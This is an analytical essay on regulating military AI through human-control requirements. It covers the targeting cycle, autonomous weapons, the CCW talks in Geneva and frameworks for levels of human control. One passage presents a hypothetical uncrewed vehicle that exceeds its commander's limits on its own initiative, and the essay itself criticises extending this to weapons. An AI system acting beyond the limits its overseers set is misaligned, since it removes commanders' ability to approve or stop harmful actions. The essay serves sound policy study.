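# Human-machine interaction requirements in the regulation of military AI

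## Military AI and the human role in targeting

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, much of it for office work or logistics, such as scheduling repairs and moving supplies. Governments have argued mostly about its use in targeting, the process of choosing whom or what to attack and then carrying out the attack. Software can do some of that work in place of soldiers and can influence the choices they still make. One way to regulate military AI is to set requirements for human-machine interaction, meaning how tasks, information and authority are divided between people and a system, from its design to its use. Which requirements are sensible depends on how targeting works.

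### The targeting cycle

In a large military, an attack results from many decisions by many people. Commanders set objectives, analysts list possible targets, and planners choose weapons and assign units before anyone attacks a particular vehicle or building. Doctrine differs between countries, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several national versions into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the pursuit of a single target into finer steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps can overlap, and a team may have to return to an earlier one.

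To find a target, a force collects data from aircraft, radar receivers or special forces teams until it detects something that might warrant attack. Analysts then assess each detection. They may pursue it, keep observing it if they cannot identify it, discard it, or enter it on a no-strike list. Software can filter and flag the data, and some of this assessment happens long before any mission. Blanchard and Bruun describe tools that compare a person's daily movements with those of people already under suspicion and nominate that person as a possible target when the patterns match.

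Fixing means pointing sensors at a possible target to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. The team also estimates how long the target will stay within reach, which determines the time available for the remaining steps. Tracking means observing the target until the attack has had its effect. If the sensors lose the target, the team will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again. Computers can combine readings from several sensors and follow movement without tiring. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target arrives at a given place.

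People make most of the judgements in the step that the manual calls "target". Staff check that the target still fits the commander's guidance, that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no restriction protects the target. They estimate the harm to civilians and their property, match a weapon to the target and propose an option, which someone with the authority then approves. Software can rank the options, suggest a munition or model the blast. But where civilians may die, officers may not decide "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" under the manual, and they must refer some cases as high as the secretary of defense or the president.

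In the engage step, those who carry out the attack must receive and understand the order. They keep checking the target's identity during the attack, in case a change on the ground alters the decision. If a machine selects and strikes targets by itself, there is no separate order for each one. The last step, assessment, begins with a first look at whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. AI tools can also help here, but under the manual, this first look is not enough to recommend another strike unless a miss is confirmed.

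Automation can join these steps together. *JP 3-60* notes that even without AI, a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can run through nearly the whole sequence with a much shorter approval process. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Autonomy in weapons systems* describes a more ambitious version, which the US Air Force's chief of staff presented at the Dubai Airshow in 2019. In a simulated attack on an enemy ship, a satellite detected the vessel and passed the data to surveillance aircraft and command posts, and a destroyer received the task of firing a missile. The only decision left to a human was whether to fire. Because this was a simulation, it is better evidence of what the Air Force wanted than of what it could do. A person who decides only at that point depends on machines for everything they know about the target.

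### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without an operator carrying out those steps. The Israeli Harpy is an existing example. It is a loitering munition, which *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) defines as a weapon that stays over an area for a prolonged period and waits for targets to appear. The Harpy waits for emissions from an air-defence radar and dives at the source. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but which radar it strikes, and when, depends on what its sensors detect.

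The software in an autonomous weapon generally holds a target profile, which describes what to attack in terms that sensors can recognise. The weapon attacks when its sensors detect a match. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that, as a result, the people who configure and launch the weapon will not necessarily know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. Such weapons do not require AI, and some writers count landmines among them because a mine also "selects" whoever steps on it. The worry is that AI would let autonomous weapons operate in cluttered, changing surroundings and target individual people.

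A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts analyses, recommendations and predictions among the outputs of such tools. Israel has used one in Gaza called Habsora, or "Gospel". According to reports that Blanchard and Bruun cite, it combines intelligence from many inputs and recommends targets, while people authorise the strikes.

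An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system harms no one until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Decision-support systems are also used in much more of the targeting cycle, from early target lists to damage assessment, than autonomous weapons, which operate during the mission.

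The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is real but not very stable. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator fires at the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Whether it is an autonomous weapon therefore depends on a setting. Decision-support software can also become an autonomous weapon in practice, with no change of setting. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this happens when recommendations arrive quickly and operators approve them without much checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

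### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often sort weapons by a person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction", according to a definition quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026). A Patriot in manual mode has a human in the loop, and a Patriot in auto-fire mode has a human on the loop so long as its crew can still override it. The human is out of the loop once a Harpy has launched and nobody can recall it.

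Labels such as "human in the loop" are convenient but less informative than they seem. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, notes that "loop" may refer to anything from high-level strategy to a real-time task, so a claim that a human is in the loop means little unless it specifies which loop. Human involvement can also change during a single operation.

A more serious problem is that the labels describe a person's position but not what that person knows or can do. Two officers who must each approve a strike could both be in the loop, even if one has an hour, the original drone footage, a lawyer at hand and the freedom to refuse, while the other has twenty seconds, a map coordinate and a confidence score. An operator on the loop may be no better placed than the second officer. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists some reasons: people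 who supervise a mostly reliable machine grow bored, the machine may act too quickly for anyone to object, and remote supervisors also face network delays.

A person who is out of the loop can still have substantial control over an autonomous weapon, because much of that control comes before launch, through the choice of target type, area and duration. For example, a crew might release a weapon for ten minutes against one type of warship, over a stretch of sea the crew has just searched. That crew may be better able to predict what will happen than an officer who approves a target based on a coordinate and a score.

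### The rules of attack and legal review

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker uses. Three of its rules matter most for targeting. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

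Applying the legal rules on targeting takes more than recognising shapes. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC applies that test to the infrastructure and services of technology companies, which can become lawful targets when a warring party's use of them meets both conditions. A building's status may change within a day. The rule on proportionality sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" civilian harm.

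Users of an autonomous weapon make these assessments before they activate it, and the assessments may become outdated if the weapon then operates for a long time or in changing surroundings. It is also unclear how far a commander may rely on a probabilistic recommendation from a decision support system when the law requires a judgement about the specific attack and its location.

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if people can foresee its effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace what happened back to whoever was responsible. They also find that IHL does not specify in general how much human involvement this takes. Some states read IHL as concerned only with effects, which would allow a military to use any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results. Others think it also requires humans to make certain evaluations themselves,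 in which case even a machine that made no errors would not be enough. This disagreement, which better sensors will not resolve, underlies much of the diplomatic debate over autonomous weapons.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states that are party to it to check, before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own legal reviews, and the protocol sets up no outside body to inspect them. The requirement clearly covers autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether it covers decision-support software, which informs attacks but does not carry them out. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC believes states should review such software if it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. States have not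 yet addressed the question systematically.

### Dual-use technology and the talks in Geneva

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes, and much of the software in question was not originally developed for military use. Blanchard and Bruun mention a chatbot that Scale AI, a US start-up, advertised as a tool to help choose the munition for destroying a given target. The chatbot ran on a language model from Meta that other customers could use for civilian work.

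States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981 and restricts particular kinds of arms, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The treaty has 128 states parties, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties took up the subject in 2013, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is open to every party, and states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaigners may attend. Its first report, in 2017, urged that its work should not hamper civilian research, since the technology has both civilian and military uses.

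The parties decide by consensus, which keeps the major military powers in the talks but lets any party block a proposal. Consensus worked for blinding lasers, a niche weapon that states could easily give up, but many militaries regard autonomy as closer in importance to the combustion engine, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning. The group did adopt a report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of remarks by its chair. But at the treaty's review conference that November, the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

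### What a rule on military AI could govern

A rule that governed AI technology would have to separate a military language model from the civilian model it is built on, and it would miss autonomous weapons that contain no AI. A rule for a class of weapons, such as autonomous weapons, would avoid these problems. But a Patriot air defense system would move in and out of that class as its mode changed, and Gospel, which recommends targets, would never fall within it. A rule could also govern targets. The ICRC and many states want to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people. This would draw a fairly clear line, but weapons aimed at vehicles or buildings can also kill civilians.

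The remaining option is to regulate the human role. Such a rule could cover both autonomous weapons and on-screen recommendations, at any step of the targeting cycle, but only if states can agree on what it requires. According to a critical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), some readers take "meaningful" human control to mean a hand on the trigger, while for others it could extend to control shared among everyone who develops and deploys the system. States still have to decide which of these options a rule should govern. If they choose the human role, they will need to specify which people must know what, at which step, and what those people must still be able to stop.

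## Why the human role became an object of regulation

When states began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, many delegations assumed they had to define the weapon before they could restrict it, as earlier negotiators had done with landmines. A few years later, much of the debate concerned what people must do when they use force. The focus changed partly because rules about weapons and rules about human conduct would cover different cases.

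### Five possible objects of a rule

Besides the technology, a category of weapon, the target and the human role, a rule could govern the predictability of a weapon's effects.

| Object of the rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Every military use of AI, including software that never fires a weapon | Autonomous weapons that contain no AI |
| Weapon category | Any system that fits the definition | Decision-support software, and weapons whose status changes with a setting |
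| Target | Autonomous attacks on a given class of target, such as people | Civilians who die in attacks on vehicles or buildings |
| Predictability | Weapons that behave erratically or operate where their users cannot foresee the result | Weapons that reliably kill without anyone having judged the attack |
| Human role | Autonomous weapons and decision support, at any step of the targeting cycle | Harm that people cause while performing their role as required |

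The technology itself is the weakest candidate for regulation. Terminal defence systems, which shoot down missiles and shells shortly before impact, have selected and engaged targets for decades without machine learning. A rule on AI would not cover these systems, and it would also burden civilians. According to *Stepping back from the brink*, the main innovators in autonomy are technology companies and universities, and the software costs almost nothing to copy.

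One simple rule would allow weapons more autonomy against equipment than against people. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, raises this possibility. But armed forces have often used weapons for purposes their designers never intended, so troops might still use a weapon built to attack equipment against people.

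The closest alternative to regulating the human role is regulating predictability. As UNIDIR explains, a system that is predictable at sea may not be predictable in a city, and one that behaves as its programmer expected may still surprise a commander. Even a predictable action can have surprising results in a particular place. Predictability therefore depends on who uses the weapon, where, and with what knowledge, so a rule about it is partly a rule about users. Such a rule does not address a weapon that reliably strikes whatever matches its target profile when nobody has considered whether the attack is justified. People who think the law of war covers only effects would not consider this a gap.

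### Sauer's argument for regulating functions

*Stepping back from the brink* is by Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and a member of a committee that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He treats autonomy as a matter of functions, so a weapon is autonomous in a given function if a machine performs that function instead of a person. A drone that flies itself between waypoints already performs part of the search for a target, and if its software also selects and engages targets, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Designers can add such functions to almost any current or future system.

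He next argues that inspectors cannot count autonomous weapons as they counted arms under older arms control agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out counting rules for nuclear forces, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe depended on counts of military hardware. But the outside of an autonomous weapon does not reveal how far it depends on people. Some of its components may be software, and others may be a long way from the launcher.

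Sauer concludes that the attempt to define LAWS was "misconceived from the very beginning" and that states should instead decide when a machine may perform a function and when a person must, especially in selecting and engaging targets.

The record of the talks partly supports him. Some states tried to exempt terminal defence systems by calling them "automatic", although engineers have no agreed line between automatic and autonomous machines. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describe similar disputes in 2019. India suggested that the ability to learn or to redefine a mission should be a key characteristic of LAWS, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Russia objected to treating autonomy as a key characteristic, since many existing weapons have it. Many states then called for a "technology-neutral approach"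 centred on the human element.

The first premise, however, supports Sauer's conclusion more strongly than the second. A software update can turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one, or produce a weapon that the drafters of a list never imagined, whereas a duty attached to a function applies to whatever machine performs it. Such a duty still needs a definition of the functions that trigger it, but the definition can be broad because it no longer has to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. The second premise, that inspection is difficult, counts against both kinds of rule. An inspector who cannot see how far a weapon depends on people also cannot see whether people performed the functions that a rule assigned to them.

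The duty must also vary with circumstances, as Sauer shows by comparing a frigate with a tank. The frigate's combat system fires only at incoming anti-ship missiles, and the crew switches it to autonomous mode for brief periods on the open sea. Sauer considers it under human control even though it selects and engages targets by itself. The tank uses an AI-enabled gun to speed up targeting in a city, where he argues that a person who understands the situation must trigger every shell. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to include the frigate's system or make an exception for it.

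Sauer and Elvira Rosert, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, distinguish such a ban, which requires states to give up an object or practice, from a positive obligation, which requires them to do something, in this case keep the use of force under human control. An obligation to keep control also rules out weapons that make control impossible, but it leads to different arguments than a ban does. Lawyers applying a ban to the Patriot air-defence system would dispute whether it belongs to the forbidden class, while those applying an obligation would ask what its crew knew and could do during an engagement. Sauer himself moved towards favouring an obligation; his *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) still called for a ban.

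A ban has a political advantage over an obligation because campaigners find it easier to stigmatise an object than a badly organised procedure. Rosert and Sauer doubt that this advantage applies to autonomous weapons. Landmines and blinding lasers cause recognisable injuries, while a missile causes the same wounds whether a person or a computer selected the target.

### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

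The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal review. The idea appears in the group's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. The government had assured parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In a 2011 doctrine note, however, the Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and added that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

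The two statements can be reconciled because someone always sets some parameters for a mission, so a government can describe even a fully autonomous weapon as being under human control. Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule out that reading. It wanted control over individual attacks, which required adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. One attack could include several target objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed fresh consideration. Article 36 (2015) later told members of parliament that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. On that view, a careless approval of a recommendation can fail to meet the standard, as can an autonomous strike.

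As the phrase spread, many speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR observed in 2014 that people were variously demanding control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. These demands differ greatly, because an army might control a weapon system through careful testing and maintenance while nobody considers any particular attack.

Many states nevertheless welcomed the concept of meaningful human control as a basis for discussion at a CCW meeting in May 2014. Campaigners used it to describe what they opposed. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without such control. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) reported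 an emerging consensus that the talks should centre on the form of human control. It advised Britain to explain what control it would retain before trying again to define the weapons.

States agreed on the topic more readily than on the word "control". According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Australia and the United States argued that people could interpret the word in different or even contradictory ways, and the United States preferred "human judgement". The GGE agreed on ten possible guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The CCW's parties adopted all eleven that November. At the United States' insistence, the group's 2019 report stopped using "human control" as a stand-alone phrase, which Brazil and Costa Rica criticised. "Human-machine interaction" became the overarching term, which allowed states to agree that the human role mattered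 while still disagreeing about how large it should be.

### Principles (c) and (j)

The added principle, (c), provides that human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the use of weapons in this area complies with international law. The interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Its quality and extent depend on the operational context, the characteristics and capabilities of the whole system, and other factors.

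Supporters of a control requirement can cite this text's premise that lawful use depends on the relationship between people and machines. Opponents can reply that the text sets no minimum for any stage, so careful design and testing might be enough. Under principle (b), people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but a commander can be held responsible for an attack they never considered. States also affirmed all eleven principles without prejudice to later discussions.

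Principle (j) asks states to ensure that measures taken under the CCW do not slow the development of intelligent autonomous technologies for peaceful purposes or restrict access to them. A ban on a technique such as machine learning would conflict with this principle, but a rule about who verifies a target or approves an attack would not, because civilian research, such as a university laboratory's work on image recognition, involves neither. Together, the two principles favour rules on how armed forces use machines over rules on which technologies may be developed.

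The principles do not fully separate military from civilian AI. Principle (c) extends to the design of a weapon, so an army that builds a commercial model into a targeting system may need test records or a different interface from the developer. The developer could hardly invoke (j), which protects only peaceful uses. Cases are harder when one product serves both military and civilian customers. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire new weapons should consider proliferation and the risk that terrorist groups will obtain them, and measures against those risks could restrict the access that (j) protects. The principles give no order of priority. Peaceful-use clauses in older treaties treat such conflicts in more detail.

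### The objection that the standard is too vague

The wording allows very different readings. According to UNIDIR, some people think control requires a human decision on each attack, while others think reliable design can be enough.

Defenders reply that the law of war already relies on terms that no treaty defines precisely. UNIDIR gives "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" as examples. Sauer adds that the law defines civilians only by what they are not, and that nobody can quantify proportionality.

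This is a good reply to the complaint that the standard is unclear in borderline cases, but a weaker one when the disagreement is about the standard's core requirement. Two lawyers may disagree about whether the expected harm from an attack is excessive, but they agree that someone has to compare it with the military advantage. States that argue about human control do not all agree that a person must consider the particular attack.

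More precise standards could rule out weapons that are already accepted. UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014. Sauer recommends that states exchange case studies, then set minimum design standards and levels of supervision that vary with the weapon, its surroundings, its targets and the length of the mission. This could make the standard usable, but states would still have to choose between the two readings of control, because case studies of what crews did cannot settle whether the law should require more.

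### The objection that existing law is enough

In 2013 the British government opposed a new treaty because it considered existing IHL sufficient. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the states that took this view in 2019. They have a serious case, since IHL and the duty of legal review already cover autonomous weapons. The United States also argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so improve compliance with IHL, in which case a new restriction might leave civilians worse off.

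Article 36 answered the British version with a dilemma. If Britain believed that existing law ruled out fully autonomous attacks, it should say so and support a treaty that explicitly banned them. If it believed that the law allowed them, existing law did not secure the human control that ministers had promised. The ministry's doctrine note suggested that Britain held the second view. The dilemma is weaker against a government that never promised control over each attack and judges weapons by their results.

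To answer such a government, Article 36 needs its deeper argument. The doctrine note described distinction and proportionality as problems that would be difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 objected that these rules require moral judgement, and that the law draws its authority from people who could break it but choose to comply. On this view, a machine that merely produced acceptable outcomes would not be complying with the law. The argument rests on a claim about the law's purpose, and states that read IHL as concerned with effects can consistently reject it. The present treaties leave the question open, but states could settle it by agreeing a new rule.

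Some states sought a compromise. In 2019 France and Germany proposed a political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct. Portugal proposed a review of how existing law applies, which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin compare to the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies. Either proposal could have clarified what states expect of one another without a treaty negotiation, but would not have created a new legal duty. Austria pointed out that national legal reviews do not create a common standard.

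### The cost in speed and accuracy

Human decisions take time, and some attacks allow very little. A remote operator also needs a communications link, which the enemy may jam. UNIDIR asked how people could keep control when the link is jammed, or in a war between equally advanced forces whose machines act faster than anyone can follow. Sauer accepts that speed is probably the main military reason for autonomy. He also describes the claim that machines could fight more humanely because they do not panic or seek revenge and can wait before returning fire.

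A requirement for human involvement need not mean that a person approves every shot. A frigate's crew, for example, can exercise control by restricting a defensive system to a narrow purpose, a particular setting and a short period of autonomous operation, without slowing the ship's defences. Such requirements could also work without a communications link, because the crew sets the limits in advance.

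Sauer further argues that slowness can be useful. In a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, players set simulated forces to "full auto" to signal resolve, which in one case led to unintended escalation. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite reported American missile launches. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and correctly reported a false alarm. These examples support keeping people in decisions that could start or widen a war. They are much weaker evidence for requiring a human decision when a ship has seconds to stop a missile, and Petrov's sound instinct does not show that people usually correct machines' errors.

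Requiring a human decision is therefore a real disadvantage in the cases between the frigate and the nuclear command post. In Sauer's example, a tank crew must trigger each shell, and an opponent without that rule may fire first. A harder problem would arise if machines became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, because a mandatory human choice might then lead to more civilian deaths. Sauer thought in 2021 that the technology could not yet improve compliance with IHL but might do so eventually. If it does, supporters of the requirement will have to defend it on moral grounds or limit it to decisions in which human judgement still helps.

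### Weapons aimed at people

The main moral argument rests on human dignity, and it leads some of its supporters to want more than a requirement for human control. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, observe that the usual legal objection, that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, implies that the weapons would become acceptable once they could. The dignity objection applies regardless of the error rate. Sauer argues that letting an algorithm decide to kill someone reduces the victim to a data point, which wrongs combatants as well as civilians.

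He cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state could not use the passengers as mere instruments to save others. The analogy is imperfect, since the passengers were innocent and the law of war permits attacks on combatants. A sceptic could add that an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider its victims individually either. The view still has wide appeal. Polling by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which has an interest in the result, found that 61 per cent of respondents worldwide opposed autonomous weapons in 2018, mostly because they thought they crossed a moral line.

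If the argument is right, a requirement for human control may permit too much. A crew could choose a small area and a short period, release a weapon that attacks anyone who matches a profile, and have considerable control over the operation without knowing who will die. Human Rights Watch would prohibit systems that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select human targets. It would also prohibit weapons that always operate without meaningful human control and impose positive obligations on the use of the rest.

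A focus on the human role is compatible with such prohibitions. *Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons* (Minor and Moyes, 2025) describes a "two-tier structure" that combines a prohibition with positive obligations, and reports wide support for it. Minor and Moyes also want stronger treatment of weapons that target people, partly because biased design could put particular groups at risk. Even Sauer allows for borderline cases. He thinks automatic defensive fire that endangered pilots could be acceptable if a frigate faced a mass attack by missiles and perhaps crewed aircraft.

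A prohibition on autonomous weapons aimed at people would not cover decision-support systems. Someone who approves a name from a machine's list every twenty seconds has formally chosen each victim, but it is hard to see how this respects the victim's dignity much more than an autonomous strike does. Only a rule about the quality of human involvement would address this practice.

### From control to command

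The vocabulary is still disputed. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November, uses "meaningful human control", while *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the term. It argues that "control" suits simple machines under close supervision but cancels the benefits of more capable ones. An enemy will try to cut the links that supervision depends on, and a force that waits for human intervention may lose to a faster one.

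Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result of a mission and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Under meaningful human command, the subordinate could be a machine that acts within the commander's intent. Accountability would depend more on the whole unit's norms and procedures and less on one operator's ability to intervene. Devitt had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different scheme based on advance instructions, by analogy with the directives patients leave about their medical care.

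Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle cannot get its message through, so it takes the detour on its own initiative, and the commander approves the decision afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good performance, comparable with that expected of a human subordinate.

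The example is persuasive because the vehicle is saving someone. A weapon that lost contact and left its approved area because its software predicted that the commander would want an attack could kill people before the commander could approve or reject the attack. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list the intent to harm among the features that distinguish military robotics. They also accept that mutual trust, a foundation of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts. Verifying that a machine works within the same norms as a soldier remains a challenge, and they would use constraints to shape its choices because its actions will not always be predictable. That unpredictability is hard to reconcile with the demand that users foresee and limit the effects of an attack.

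Some of the conflict between command and control comes from defining control narrowly. Hepworth and colleagues take meaningful human control to involve direct oversight and the ability to intervene, whereas Sauer also counts limits set in advance. By his definition, a commander who sets the targets, area and duration of an attack exercises control without steering the weapon. The remaining disagreement is over whether a machine may ever relax those limits by itself. A weapon allowed to do so is hard to reconcile with Article 36's requirement of control over individual attacks.

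## What a human-machine interaction requirement contains

An army can do little with an order to keep humans in control of a weapon until someone specifies who must do what, when, and with what information. In 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC gathered experts to work this out for fictional but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which reports the results, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the user of an autonomous weapon must have reasonable certainty about its effects in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgement over the use of force in the specific attack. They sort the measures for achieving this into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment of use, and interaction between people and the weapon while it operates.

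### The three kinds of control

Designers and mission planners set the limits on the weapon before launch. Designers decide what kinds of target it can recognise, whether its users can restrict where and for how long it operates, and what it does if something goes wrong. A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves the area. Planners then choose the settings for a particular mission. For example, they may restrict the weapon to attacking tanks in one valley for the next ten minutes, and mark the valley's hospitals and schools as places it must not attack. They need to know how well the sensors distinguish tanks from other vehicles, what is in the valley, and how many munitions of what type the weapon can release. Negotiators in Geneva later drew on limits of this kind.

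Such limits work without a communications link, but they fail when the settings no longer match the situation. Sensors can measure heat or weight, but legal protection can depend on what a person is doing, and a heat sensor cannot distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who is fighting. Vehicle types that both soldiers and civilians drive cause a similar problem, unless planners can keep civilian vehicles out of the area. Boulanin and colleagues therefore consider technical profiles insufficient on their own. They also warn that a weapon becomes less predictable the farther it can move and the longer it runs.

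Commanders apply the second kind of control when they choose or alter the place of attack. A navy may declare an exclusion zone and use radar and radio to keep civilian ships and aircraft out. On land, troops may put up fences and signs or broadcast warnings. Some of this work happens before the weapon is activated, but someone has to keep watching the area and enforcing its boundary until the weapon is off. This requires a recent survey of the area and a way to detect changes in it.

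Exclusion zones can fail to protect civilians. Armies fenced and marked minefields, but these measures did not protect civilians effectively, and the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines. A sign does not help someone who cannot read it or has no other road to take, and troops in a populated area may have no reliable way to keep civilians out. Entering an exclusion zone also does not make someone a lawful target, so attackers must still make the judgements that the law requires.

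Operators and commanders exercise the third kind of control, interaction, while the weapon is running. They may select each target themselves, or supervise the weapon and intervene. What they know depends on their equipment, which might show live video of the target and the street around it or only a symbol on a radar screen. Interaction fails if the enemy jams the link or if commands arrive too late. The delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. Boredom and automation bias also weaken interaction.

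One remedy is to use more supervisors. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

*people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1*

The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. An army that bought drones to save labour would gain little at these staffing levels, so anyone who wants to use them in large numbers has to rely more on the other two kinds of control.

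Each kind can partly compensate for weaknesses in the others. If the enemy is likely to jam the link, planners can choose a narrower target profile and a stricter fail-safe. Boulanin and colleagues expect most attacks to require all three kinds. They think supervision or direct control is likely to be necessary in all attacks on people, because a combatant may surrender at any moment. For attacks on objects, they think the first two kinds may be enough in some narrow circumstances. They do not accept that careful work at earlier stages can replace control at the point of use.

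The scheme fits decision-support software less well. A program that recommends targets does not roam an area, so nearly everything depends on how the operator interacts with it, especially whether the operator really checks its recommendations.

The scheme also does not specify how much control is enough. It sets no threshold for "reasonable certainty", and two armies could combine the measures quite differently and both claim to comply.

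### If-then rules and five levels of shared control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose firmer rules. They start from three purposes of human control: to let a person stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, to ensure that someone is accountable if the weapon breaks the law, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

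They then argue that no single formula achieves this for every weapon. They think the Dutch government's approach, in which commanders exercise control while planning an attack, is too permissive when a weapon searches for targets that nobody has identified. Requiring the same close control over every weapon would be too strict, because it could outlaw defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

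Their alternative is a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the machine. It covers whether the weapon defends or attacks, whether it pursues planned targets or targets of opportunity, whether people are among the targets, whether civilians are nearby, and whether the machine can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm. The "then" part prescribes one of five levels of shared control, which they adapt from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

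| Level | What the program does | What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Planned attacks on known targets, or places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
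| L4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises and can override or abort | Purely defensive systems |
| L5 | Selects and engages targets within the mission's goals | Sets the goals beforehand | Not allowed, unless the limits are so tight that every targeting decision is traceable to a person |

States would have to agree internationally on each exception to the default. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would count strongly in favour of L1 or L2.

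The difference between L2 and L3 is easy to overlook because a person authorises every attack at both. At L2 the operator has to compare targets and choose one, whereas at L3 the program has already selected a target and the operator's easiest response is to agree.

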